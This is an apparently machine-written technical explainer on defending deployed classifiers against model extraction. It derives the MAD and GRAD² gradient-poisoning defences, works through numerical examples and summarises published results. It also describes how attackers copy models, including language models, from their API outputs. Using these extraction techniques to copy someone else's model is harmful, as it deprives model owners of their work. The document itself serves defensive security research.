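# Defending a deployed model against extraction by estimating the attacker's training gradients with a surrogate

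## How a model is copied from its answers, and where gradients come in

Model extraction, or model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the answers the original gives to queries. The owner, who deploys the original, usually offers it through a prediction API, which returns the model's output for each input a customer sends while the parameters stay on the owner's servers. A customer can save these answers and train another model on them. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed a defence that disrupts this training. The owner alters each answer slightly, choosing the alteration so that training on it moves the copy's parameters in a bad direction. To choose well, the owner needs to estimate how the copy would react to a given answer. Because the copy is on the attacker's machine, the owner does this calculation on a stand-in model,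 called the surrogate.

### Copying a model, step by step

Some early attacks needed no training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied simple models by solving equations. A logistic regression on d input features has d + 1 parameters, and each probability it returns gives one linear equation in them, so d + 1 queries are enough to work out the model. Their attack on a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service used 650 queries and produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input the researchers tested.

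Algebra of this kind does not carry over to deep networks. When Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried it on image classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*, the copies did no better than chance. They replaced it with a procedure that later work on defences uses as a standard attack. The attacker first picks a query set, such as the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet competition, which need not relate to the owner's task. They send some of these images to the API and store each with its answer. Then they choose an architecture, start it from weights already trained on ImageNet, and train it on the stored pairs until its answers resemble the owner's. The paper puts the cost of a reasonable copy of one image-analysis API at $30. In the experiments of *Prediction Poisoning*, 50,000 queries gave a copy with 74.6% accuracy on Caltech256 (256 object categories), compared with 80.0% for the original.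 On CUB200 (200 bird species), the copy reached 65.1%, compared with 80.4%.

The procedure resembles distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. But a developer who distils their own model has its training data, the true labels and the raw scores behind its probabilities, all of which the attacker lacks. Attackers copy language models in much the same way, by collecting generated text, including the reasoning traces that a model writes before its final answer. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite a campaign disclosed by Anthropic that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

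### From an answer to a parameter update

A classifier with K classes first computes K unbounded scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting vector is the posterior. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the probability on one class. An altered answer must stay on the simplex to remain a list of probabilities.

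Let y be the owner's posterior on some input and p the copy's posterior on the same input. The attacker measures the disagreement between them by the cross-entropy:

H(y, p) = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ

For a fixed y, the cross-entropy is smallest when p equals y. Some attackers, including the one in Ullah and Khojasteh's threat model, minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. The two differ only by a term that depends on y and not on the copy's parameters, so training is identical.

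The copy has D parameters, collected in a vector w, and D can exceed 100 million. The gradient of the loss is a vector of D numbers, each the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter changes. Gradient descent moves w a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this over the stored pairs, usually many times. The update that an answer produces is therefore the negative gradient multiplied by the step size.

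To see how the update depends on the answer, consider the log-probability of a single class, log pₖ. It has its own gradient with respect to w, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that log-probability fastest. Stacking the K gradients as rows gives a K × D matrix, the Jacobian G of the copy's log-probabilities. The owner's answer y does not depend on w, so it passes straight through the derivative:

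−∇H(y, p) = Σₖ yₖ ∇log pₖ = Gᵀy

*Prediction Poisoning* and *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) both start from this identity, in which the update is an average of the K rows of G, weighted by the probabilities in the answer. The rows depend on the attacker's model, but the owner can influence the update by choosing the weights. The update will always be a weighted average of those rows, which limits that influence.

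There is a second way to write the same update, which separates two things that G mixes together. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and differentiating that gives

∇log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

Now let J be the K × D Jacobian of the copy's logits, with ∇zₖ as its k-th row. Multiplying the last line by yₖ, summing over k and using the fact that the yₖ add up to one yields

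Gᵀy = Jᵀ(y − p)

The term in brackets is the copy's error on this input for each class, and Jᵀ converts that error into a change in the parameters. When the copy's output matches the owner's, the term is zero and the parameters don't change.

Of the three quantities on the right, the owner knows only y. The Jacobian J and the output p belong to the copy, so the owner has to estimate them.

A small example with invented numbers shows why p matters. Take three classes (cat, dog and fox) and treat the logits as the parameters, so that J can be ignored. The owner's true posterior for a picture is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and a half-trained copy outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The clean gradient, meaning the update on the true answer, is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which raises cat and lowers dog and fox. Suppose the owner instead returns (0.45, 0.2, 0.35). Cat is still the most probable class, but the poisoned gradient,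 meaning the update on this altered answer, is (−0.05, −0.1, 0.15), which lowers cat and raises fox. The cosine between the two updates is about −0.33, so the altered answer moves the copy partly against the clean update.

The same altered answer has a quite different effect on a copy at an earlier stage, which outputs (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The clean gradient is now (0.5, −0.2, −0.3) and the poisoned one is (0.25, −0.2, −0.05), with a cosine of about 0.90 between them. The alteration that misled the first copy mostly helps this one, because 0.45 for cat is still an improvement on 0.2.

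An owner with a good estimate of J but a poor estimate of p can still calculate how far an altered answer shifts the update. If ỹ is the altered answer, subtracting the clean update from the poisoned one leaves Jᵀ(ỹ − y), which does not depend on p. However, the owner will misjudge the direction of the clean update, and therefore the angle between the clean and poisoned updates. In a real network, J matters at least as much as p. Each row of J has millions of entries, and J differs from input to input and changes as the copy trains.

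### What the owner and the attacker know

The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* does not know the original model's architecture, its training data, or even what its classes stand for. A copy with a different architecture, trained on images from a different source, still performs well.

A harder problem is that the owner doesn't know the copy's architecture, parameters or stage of training. The copy may not even exist yet when the owner answers, because the attacker can collect every answer first and train afterwards. In the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, the copies train on the stored answers for 50 epochs, or complete passes. Each answer is therefore used with many different values of J and p, but the owner can choose it only once.

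The owner may also be unable to tell a malicious query from an honest one. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy and colleagues) assumes this and alters each answer independently, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. Honest customers receive altered answers too, so these defences work within a perturbation budget ε, usually a limit on the L1 distance between the true and the altered posterior (the sum of the absolute changes, at most 2). In the cat example the distance is 0.5, already a heavy alteration for anyone who relies on the probabilities.

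Attackers differ mainly in the queries they can get hold of. Mazeika and colleagues call an attacker distribution-aware if the queries share content with the owner's training data, and knowledge-limited if they do not. To attack a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday categories, their knowledge-limited attacker sends images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other categories. The distribution-aware attacker sends ImageNet photographs from classes that overlap with the owner's. Without any defence, the copies reached these accuracies:

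| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 81.4% |
| Copy by a knowledge-limited attacker | 89.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Copy by a distribution-aware attacker | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |

The paper calls distribution-aware attacks far more effective. Its results support this for CIFAR-100, but on the other two tasks the gap is about one point. The overlapping query sets for the CIFAR tasks were also large (183,763 and 161,653 images, compared with 50,000 in a CIFAR training set), so the number of images may explain part of the advantage.

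Researchers disagree about which of the two attackers is more realistic. *D-ADD* (2025) assumes that attackers typically have little or no access to the owner's training data and must use substitute or generated images. Ullah and Khojasteh assume the attacker has unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the owner's training data, partly because defences that look for unusual queries fail against such an attacker.

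Attackers who lack suitable data can generate their queries instead, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attacks with generative models needed millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needed thousands. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), 5,000 queries were enough to produce a copy with 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for the original. Older generator-based attacks stayed below 14% on the same budget. Model owners can therefore no longer ignore attackers who lack suitable data.

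### Why rounding and hiding were not enough

One possible defense against copying is to return less information with each answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on softmax regressions, the multi-class version of logistic regression. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only class labels. With up to 100 times as many queries, an attacker who saw only labels could still reach over 99% agreement with the original model.

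In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues repeated the test on deep networks with the most severe version of this policy, in which the owner returns nothing but the top-1 label, the single most probable class. Against the Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR-10 this cost the copy 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The largest loss they saw was 23.4 points, on CUB200. One likely reason for the difference is how much the probabilities contain beyond the label. Ullah and Khojasteh measured a CIFAR-10 classifier whose median top probability on test images was above 0.99999, and for such a model the posterior and the bare label are almost the same vector. A classifier for 200 bird species has more to give away about which species look alike. (The queries in the 2020 experiment were CIFAR-100 images, on which a CIFAR-10 model would be less sure of itself, so this cannot be the whole explanation.)

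Even the loss on CUB200 required making the answers less useful to honest customers. Returning only the label moved the posteriors by an L1 distance of about 1, half the possible maximum, and removed every indication of how sure the model was. Companies nevertheless accepted a milder form of this tradeoff. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2022 that two language-model services, the OpenAI API and AI21 Studio, returned only the top 2% and 0.03% of posterior values, respectively.

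Labels give an attacker less information than logits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so labels cannot determine the logits. Ito, Miura and Todo found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that recovering a network's exact parameters from labels can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. But an attacker who wants a working copy needs only a model that predicts the right class, not the exact parameters or the scale of the logits.

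The identity Gᵀy makes it fairly clear why these passive measures do so little. Rounding barely changes the weights in the average, so it barely changes the update. Returning only the label replaces the average with a single row of G, the one for the class to which the owner's model assigns the highest probability, and a step along that row still raises the copy's probability for that class. Neither measure uses G, whereas the angle-maximising defence of *Prediction Poisoning* estimates G on a surrogate and chooses the altered answer according to the update it would cause.

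## Maximising the angle between the clean and the poisoned gradient

Orekondy and colleagues call their defence Maximizing Angular Deviation (MAD). For each query, the owner looks for the altered answer whose gradient on the surrogate makes the largest possible angle with the gradient for the true answer.

### The objective and its constraints

With G now computed on the surrogate, the clean gradient is Gᵀy and the poisoned gradient is Gᵀỹ. MAD scales both to length one and maximises the squared distance between them:

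max over ỹ of ‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

For two unit vectors at an angle θ, this squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ). It rises from 0 when the two updates point in the same direction to 4 when they point in opposite directions, so maximising it also maximises the angle.

The altered answer ỹ must stay on the probability simplex and within the perturbation budget ε. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires ỹ to have the same top-1 label as the original answer y. The owner has to choose only the budget and does not need to retrain the deployed model.

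The objective divides by the lengths of the updates, so their size doesn't affect the score. An answer that moves the copy at right angles to the clean gradient gets the same score whether the step is tiny or large.

### How the solver finds an answer

The obvious method, starting at y and climbing the objective step by step, works badly. At ỹ = y the objective is zero, its lowest possible value, and it rises in nearly every direction from there. Where the climb ends therefore depends on where it happens to start, and Orekondy and colleagues found that it often stops at a poor local maximum. They use a search over the corners of the simplex instead:

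1. Compute the posterior y with the owner's model.
2. Compute G for the same input on the surrogate, using one backward pass per class. The default surrogate has fixed random weights, which defended better in their tests than trained ones.
3. Measure the angle to the clean gradient at each of the K corners, and keep the corner y* with the largest angle.
4. Move from y in a straight line towards y* until the budget runs out.

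At a corner, Gᵀỹ is a single row of G, so the third step finds the class whose row points furthest away from the clean gradient. The last step is

ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*, with α = min(ε/‖y − y*‖₁, 1)

The paper's pseudocode has max where this formula has min. That must be a misprint, because with max, α would never be less than 1 and the owner would return the corner itself regardless of the budget.

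Multiplying ỹ by Gᵀ gives (1 − α)Gᵀy + αGᵀy*. The copy still receives the clean update, scaled by 1 − α, plus a push towards one wrong class.

### A three-class example

Suppose that the only trainable parameters are the output biases, one number added to each logit. J is then the identity matrix and the update is simply y − p. Take the earlier posterior (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox, a surrogate that gives each class a probability of one third, as an untrained network roughly does, and a budget of 0.5. The clean gradient is (0.367, −0.133, −0.233). At the three corners the solver finds:

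| Corner | Update at that corner | Angle to the clean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (1, 0, 0) | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | 9° |
| Dog (0, 1, 0) | (−0.333, 0.667, −0.333) | 111° |
| Fox (0, 0, 1) | (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) | 129° |

The defence picks the fox corner. The L1 distance from y to that corner is 1.8, so α is 0.5/1.8, or about 0.278, and the owner returns (0.506, 0.144, 0.350). The poisoned gradient is (0.172, −0.189, 0.017), about 43.5° from the clean one. Cat still rises, but less than half as fast as with the true answer, and fox no longer falls.

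The same budget allows a better answer. Spending the 0.5 on a move towards dog gives an angle of about 47°, even though the dog corner looked worse in the table. A small change turns a vector most when it is roughly perpendicular to the vector, whereas a change in nearly the opposite direction mostly shortens it. The dog corner is also closer to y, so the budget covers a larger fraction of the distance. Moving in a straight line towards a corner wastes some of the budget, because it takes probability from every class except the target. Moving 0.25 from cat to dog and leaving fox alone gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and an angle of about 51°, but cat and dog then tie for the top label. An owner could recover part of the lost angle with little extra computation by comparing the K final answers instead of the K corners, since G, which takes the most computation, is already available.

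Orekondy and colleagues justify the corner search with Karla Hoffman's 1981 theorem that a convex function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. But the MAD objective isn't convex. If the owner in the example returned (0.15, 0.40, 0.45), the update would be (−0.183, 0.067, 0.117), at 180° to the clean gradient, while no corner exceeds 129°. The same approach works for any network. If ỹ lies on the far side of p from y, then ỹ − p points the opposite way to y − p, and multiplying by Jᵀ preserves this reversal in the parameter update. The budget must exceed the L1 distance between y and p, which is 0.73 in the example but about 1.8 for a ten-class model that is certain of its answer and an untrained surrogate.

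So the solver is a heuristic, and Mazeika and colleagues also describe it as one. When they compared their own method with MAD in 2022, theirs produced larger angles, even though it maximises an inner product rather than an angle.

### When the top-1 label survives

Plain MAD can change the label, depending on how confident the owner's model is. If the top class has probability t and the target class has almost none, the target overtakes it once the budget ε exceeds 2t/(1 + t). This threshold is 0.995 for t = 0.99 and 0.75 for t = 0.6. A budget just below 1 therefore keeps the label on confident predictions but may change it on uncertain ones.

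MAD-argmax rules this out by searching a smaller region, the part of the simplex where the original top class is still at least as probable as any other. With cat on top, the corners of that region are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). In the example the solver picks (½, 0, ½), at 69°, and returns (0.575, 0.075, 0.350). The resulting angle is about 42°, so keeping the label costs very little there. (The uniform corner produces no update at all, so it has no angle.)

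The search becomes harder as the number of classes K grows, because the region has one corner for every set of classes that includes the top one. There are 2ᴷ⁻¹ corners, which is 512 for ten classes and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for 200. The paper describes the search as a loop over these corners, but CUB200 has 200 classes, far too many to check every corner, so any implementation needs a shortcut.

Ullah and Khojasteh wrote in 2026 that no earlier perturbation defence, including prediction poisoning, guarantees the top-1 label on each query. That is true of plain MAD, but MAD-argmax does guarantee it, because it requires every answer to keep that label. The weakness of MAD-argmax is that an attacker who trains on the labels alone avoids the perturbation completely.

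### What MAD did to the copies

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. Two classifiers were small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), and the other four were larger VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB200 and Caltech256. Three of the attacks start from 100 to 1,000 seed images and generate more queries by altering them along gradients computed on the current copy. The fourth, Knockoff Nets, was the strongest. Its copy of an undefended CIFAR-100 model reached 51.9% accuracy, while the best copy from the other three attacks reached 39.2%. Each copy had the same architecture as the owner's model, and the researchers scored both on the owner's test set.

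On MNIST, MAD cut the Knockoff copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% while lowering the owner's accuracy by less than one point. For one of the attacks with generated queries, the copy's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. On CUB200, the Knockoff copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner's fell by two points.

MAD has little effect on the owner's accuracy, but it changes the returned probabilities a lot. To bring the MNIST copy's accuracy below 80%, it needed an L1 distance of 0.95 between the clean and poisoned probabilities. For a digit that the model is certain about, this means returning a probability of about 0.53 for the right digit and 0.47 for a wrong one. A customer who only wants the label loses nothing, but one who uses the probabilities to decide when to trust the model can do very little with them. Random noise did worse, as did the reverse sigmoid, an earlier defence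 that makes the posterior more ambiguous. Both needed a distance of about 1.5 for the same effect.

The angles are modest, so it is a bit surprising that the copy loses so much while the owner loses so little. In one experiment, Orekondy and colleagues gave the defence the copy's exact parameters at every training step, which no real owner would have. With a budget just under 1 on CIFAR-10, the average angle was 24.9°. The cosine of that angle is about 0.91, so the copy still moves mostly in the right direction, and the researchers describe the effect as a slower fall in the loss. The average passed 90° only at the maximum budget of 2, where it reached 114.7° and the copy's test loss went up. The largest budget turned the updates less when the defence did not have the copy's parameters.

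Part of the damage probably comes from changed labels rather than angles. If the attacker trains until the copy fits the stored answers, the copy learns whatever labels the altered answers carry. The owner's accuracy is measured on test images similar to the model's training data. The model is usually confident on these, so a budget just below 1 doesn't change the label. The Knockoff queries are less similar. For the MNIST model they were handwritten letters, and a digit classifier should be unsure about many of them. The same budget would then change far more labels for the attacker than for an honest customer. The paper doesn't report how many query labels changed, so this is a conjecture.

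Later tests of the label-keeping version fit it reasonably well. MAD has stayed a standard point of comparison (*MISLEADER* (2025) still runs its official code as a baseline), and Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, tested it with ε = 1 and the top-1 label held fixed. They also trained copies on answers that contained nothing but the label. Against the basic Knockoff attack, the copies reached these accuracies:

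| Owner's task | No defence | MAD, label kept | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

On Caltech256, MAD hurt the copy more than returning only the label did. The two defences were about equal on CUB200 and CIFAR-10, and returning only the label worked better on CIFAR-100. MAD leaves customers with more information, since returning only the label moved some posteriors by an L1 distance close to 2. But MAD does not make a ten-class model hard to copy if it leaves the predicted label unchanged, and attackers who adapt to the defence undo most of the losses in the table.

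### How much the gradient information contributes

MAD moves probability to a wrong class and uses the surrogate's gradients to decide which one. To separate the two effects, Orekondy and colleagues ran two versions of the defence without the gradients.

One version replaces G with the identity matrix, so the solver maximises the angle between the posteriors themselves. The cosine between y and the corner for class k is then yₖ/‖y‖, so this version always moves towards the class to which the owner's model gives the lowest probability. The other version picks a corner at random. On MNIST, the random corner did worst, the identity matrix slightly better, and full MAD best. The researchers conclude that gradient information is crucial, even though it comes from a stand-in for the attacker's model.

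In the three-class example, with only output biases and a uniform p, MAD picks the least likely class, as the identity version does. So when the surrogate is untrained, any gain over that version must come from J, the part of the calculation that depends on the input image and the network's inner layers.

The results of Mazeika and colleagues make the conclusion less secure. One of their baselines moves each posterior towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which is almost the same as the random corner. The table gives the accuracy of copies made by their knowledge-limited attacker, at an average L1 distance of 0.5 and at a loss of one point in the owner's accuracy:

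| Owner's task | No defence | MAD, L1 0.5 | Random class, L1 0.5 | MAD, one point lost | Random class, one point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| CUB200 | 58.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 46.2% |

At equal L1 distance, using the gradients improved the defence by at most 1.4 points. When the owner accepted a larger accuracy loss of five points, the better defence depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, MAD held the copy's accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 86.0% under the random choice. On CUB200, the random choice worked better, holding the copy to 34.9%, compared with 37.9% under MAD.

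One possible reason for the gap on CIFAR-10 is that random errors average out. If a thousand similar pictures each get a different wrong class, the right class is still the common element, so the copy learns it anyway. A choice based on gradients may send similar pictures to the same wrong class, which is harder to average away. With 200 classes and fewer pictures of each kind, there is less averaging. Mazeika and colleagues also attribute part of MAD's weakness to its random surrogate, so their figures may understate what better gradients could do. In MAD's original form, though, the gradients seem to help clearly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

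### The cost of a query

The gradients are also what makes MAD slow. Each row of G takes its own backward pass through the surrogate, so the work grows with the number of classes. Orekondy and colleagues averaged these times over 10,000 predictions on an Nvidia V100 graphics card:

| Owner's task | Classes | Undefended | With MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.9 ms | 6.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.9 ms | 8.6 ms |
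| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 ms | 69 ms |
| CUB200 | 200 | 4.5 ms | 447 ms |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 4.9 ms | 816 ms |

On Caltech256, MAD makes a query about 165 times slower. A lighter surrogate, ResNet-34, cut query time to about 0.3 seconds. Mazeika and colleagues, using other networks and a newer graphics card, measured longer times of 0.15 seconds for CIFAR-10, 1.21 for CIFAR-100 and 2.66 for CUB200. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, MAD was one of only two defences that significantly increased response time.

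A delay of less than a second per image may be tolerable for some services, but not for a model with many more outputs. The Caltech256 figure is about 3.2 milliseconds per class. At that rate, a language model choosing among 50,000 tokens would need more than two and a half minutes for each token it generates.

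## Pushing the copy's parameters in a chosen direction

MAD is slow because it needs every row of G, and its solver may miss the best answer. Gradient redirection, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with both problems by changing the objective. The owner first picks a direction z in the space of the copy's parameters, then looks for the altered answer that moves the copy as far as possible along it. (From here on, z means this direction and not the logits.)

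### The redirection problem

The objective is the inner product of the poisoned gradient with z:

max over ỹ of ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩

As before, ỹ must lie on the probability simplex and within L1 distance ε of y. The owner again computes G on a surrogate, now one trained on the attacker's own queries.

The same inner product can be written as a sum over classes:

⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ = Σₖ ỹₖ (Gz)ₖ

Gz is a list of K numbers, one per class. The k-th number, here called the value of class k, is the inner product of ∇log pₖ with z. It measures how far the copy moves along z for each unit of probability that the answer gives to class k. Once the owner knows the values, the objective and constraints are both linear in the answer's probabilities, so this is a linear programme. Unlike MAD's objective, it has no poor local maxima where a search could get stuck.

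Only the differences between the values matter, since adding the same number to all of them raises the score of every possible answer equally. This removes one of the owner's unknowns. The earlier formula for ∇log pₖ gives

Gz = Jz − (pᵀJz)𝟏

where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. The copy's output p shifts all K values by the same amount, so it has no influence on which answer is best. If the owner fixes z in advance, J is the only thing left to estimate.

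### The greedy algorithm

A general-purpose solver would find the optimum, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of classes it could need more than 10 GB just to store the constraints for one query. They use a much simpler procedure, similar to the one for filling a knapsack with the most valuable goods when the goods are divisible:

1. Sort the classes by value.
2. Add ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value, or less if that class reaches 1 first.
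3. Take the same amount away from the class with the lowest value. If it runs out, continue with the next lowest, and so on upwards.

Suppose the posterior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the class values are Gz = (−1, 0.5, 2) and the budget is 0.4. The third class has the highest value and gains 0.2. The first class has the lowest value and can supply all of it, so the owner returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The objective starts at

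0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.25

and ends at

0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.35

The true answer would have moved the copy slightly against z, and the altered one moves it along z.

With a budget of 1.4, the third class would gain 0.7. Only 0.6 of that can come from the first class, so the other 0.1 would come from the second, and the answer would be (0, 0.2, 0.8). The problem has no constraint that preserves the top-1 label, and in this example the third class overtakes the first once the budget exceeds 0.5.

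No other answer can do better than the greedy one. Both y and ỹ sum to one, so an altered answer adds exactly as much probability as it removes, and the budget limits each amount to ε/2. The greedy answer adds probability to the class with the highest value and removes it from the lowest-valued classes that still have some, which gives the largest gain for any amount moved. Mazeika and colleagues give a formal proof by induction over the classes. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows as K log K.

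The result is optimal only for the G the owner supplies, and if the surrogate ranks the classes wrongly, the probability will go to the wrong classes.

The greedy algorithm can be compared with MAD on the earlier example with cat, dog and fox, where the posterior was (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the surrogate gave each class one third, and the budget was 0.5. If z points opposite to the clean gradient, the owner minimises the inner product between the clean and the poisoned gradient. Cat then has the lowest value and fox the highest, so the greedy algorithm returns (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). This reduces the inner product from 0.207 to 0.057, compared with 0.084 for MAD. The angle is also slightly larger, at 45.5° compared with 43.5°. The greedy algorithm does better on both measures because it leaves dog's probability unchanged.

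### Finding the class values without the Jacobian

The algorithm needs the K numbers in Gz but never G itself, which is enormous. A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) with 200 classes has about 24 million parameters, so its G would hold nearly five billion numbers for every query.

Mazeika and colleagues avoid building it with a technique called double backpropagation:

1. Run the surrogate on the query and compute the cross-entropy H(ỹ, p), treating ỹ as a variable.
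2. Backpropagate once to get the gradient with respect to the surrogate's parameters. Its negative is Gᵀỹ.
3. Take the inner product of Gᵀỹ with z, which gives a single number.
4. Backpropagate a second time, through the calculation of the first gradient, to find how that number changes with each entry of ỹ.

The number in the third step, Σₖ ỹₖ(Gz)ₖ, is linear in ỹ, so its derivative with respect to ỹ is exactly Gz whatever values ỹ had at the start. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes about as much compute as three extra forward passes, whereas MAD needs one backward pass per class.

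These are the average times per query on an Nvidia A40 graphics card, for MAD and for GRAD², the full defence that Mazeika and colleagues built on gradient redirection:

| Owner's task | Classes | MAD | GRAD² | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.15 s | 0.04 s | 3.8 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.21 s | 0.28 s | 4.3 times |
| CUB200 | 200 | 2.66 s | 0.42 s | 6.3 times |

The speedup is smaller than the number of passes suggests. Double backpropagation should take about as long for 100 classes as for 10, but GRAD² took seven times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with the same network architecture. Some other part of the implementation must slow down as the number of classes grows, so these timings may understate how fast the method can be.

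There are also faster ways to compute Gz today. Each entry is the rate at which one log-probability changes as the parameters move along z, and forward-mode differentiation computes these rates in a single pass alongside the ordinary output. The documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch recommends forward mode over double backpropagation because it is faster. If z is the same for every query, the owner could also keep a second surrogate with its weights shifted slightly along z, run both surrogates, and subtract their log-probabilities. The difference would approximate Gz, up to a scale factor, without any backpropagation.

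### One direction for every query

The method works for any z, so the owner has to choose one. The natural choice, and the closest to MAD, is to point z opposite to the clean gradient, as in the cat example. But the clean gradient differs from query to query, and the copy's parameters depend on the sum of all the updates.

In an example with two parameters and two queries, the copy's clean updates are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), which together move it by (0, 2). If the owner pushes each update backwards by a quarter of its length, the pushes are (−1, −0.25) and (1, −0.25). Their large first entries cancel, so the copy still moves in the right direction, by (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 2). If the owner instead uses pushes of about the same size, (1, 0) for both updates, they add up and the copy moves by (2, 2), which is 45° off course.

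GRAD² therefore uses the same z for every query, a vector of all ones. In effect, the defence tries to raise all of the copy's parameters together. There is no particular reason to expect this direction to be the most harmful. Mazeika and colleagues chose it as the simplest way to make the pushes consistent across queries, and they describe it only as unhelpful to the attacker. A shared z also lets the owner process queries in batches, because the owner can add up the losses for a whole batch and the second backward pass still gives the correct class values for each query. With a different z for each query, the owner would need a separate gradient for every one.

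When Mazeika and colleagues compared the two choices, the all-ones direction gave the copies a higher error at the same budget, by what they call a substantial margin. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did not confirm this in a later test, reported in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*. They ran both versions on the same three tasks, against both types of attacker and at three levels of accuracy loss for the owner. The version that opposes the clean gradient did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Four of the all-ones version's five wins came at a loss of one point, and none came at a loss of five points.

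Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but that gave them no reason to favour one of these versions over the other. They trained the surrogates for both as Mazeika and colleagues recommend. However, they used different networks (ResNet-34 for the CIFAR tasks, where Mazeika and colleagues used Wide ResNets) and trained the copies for 100 epochs, twice as long. The argument about cancellation is sound, but it doesn't show which direction works better in practice. An owner has some reason to prefer the all-ones vector if they can accept only a small loss of accuracy, but probably not if they can accept a larger one.

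A push in the all-ones direction raises every weight in the last layer by the same amount, which raises every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The last layer's parameters therefore add the same number to every class value, so the ranking of the classes depends only on the earlier layers. If raising all the earlier parameters changes the network's internal features in much the same way for every image, the same few classes will rank highest for most queries. The altered answers would then teach the copy to predict those classes too often. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report which classes gained probability, but it would explain how a push in an arbitrary direction can do so much damage.

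### What GRAD² did to the copies

The table below gives the copy's error (100% minus its accuracy) when the defence lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by one percentage point. Higher numbers are better for the owner. The distribution-aware attacker sends queries that resemble the owner's training data.

| Owner's task | Attacker | No defence | MAD | Adaptive Misinformation | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
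| CIFAR-10 | Distribution-aware | 9.0% | 12.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distribution-aware | 35.5% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| CUB200 | Distribution-aware | 40.3% | 49.6% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knowledge-limited | 10.2% | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knowledge-limited | 44.5% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| CUB200 | Knowledge-limited | 41.3% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 57.9% |

GRAD² beats MAD in every row, though on CIFAR-100 with similar queries the difference is only 0.4 points. Its best relative result is in the first row, where the copy's error is 30% higher than under MAD. The attacker's copy is still right 83.6% of the time there, compared with 91.0% without a defence.

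Adaptive Misinformation, a 2020 defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, instead uses a detector to measure how unusual each query is, and for unusual queries it mixes in the output of a second network trained to give wrong answers. It did best against the knowledge-limited attacker on CUB200, where the copy's error was 64.7%, compared with 57.9% under GRAD². The detector is much less useful when the attacker's queries resemble ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 the defence barely affected the distribution-aware attacker.

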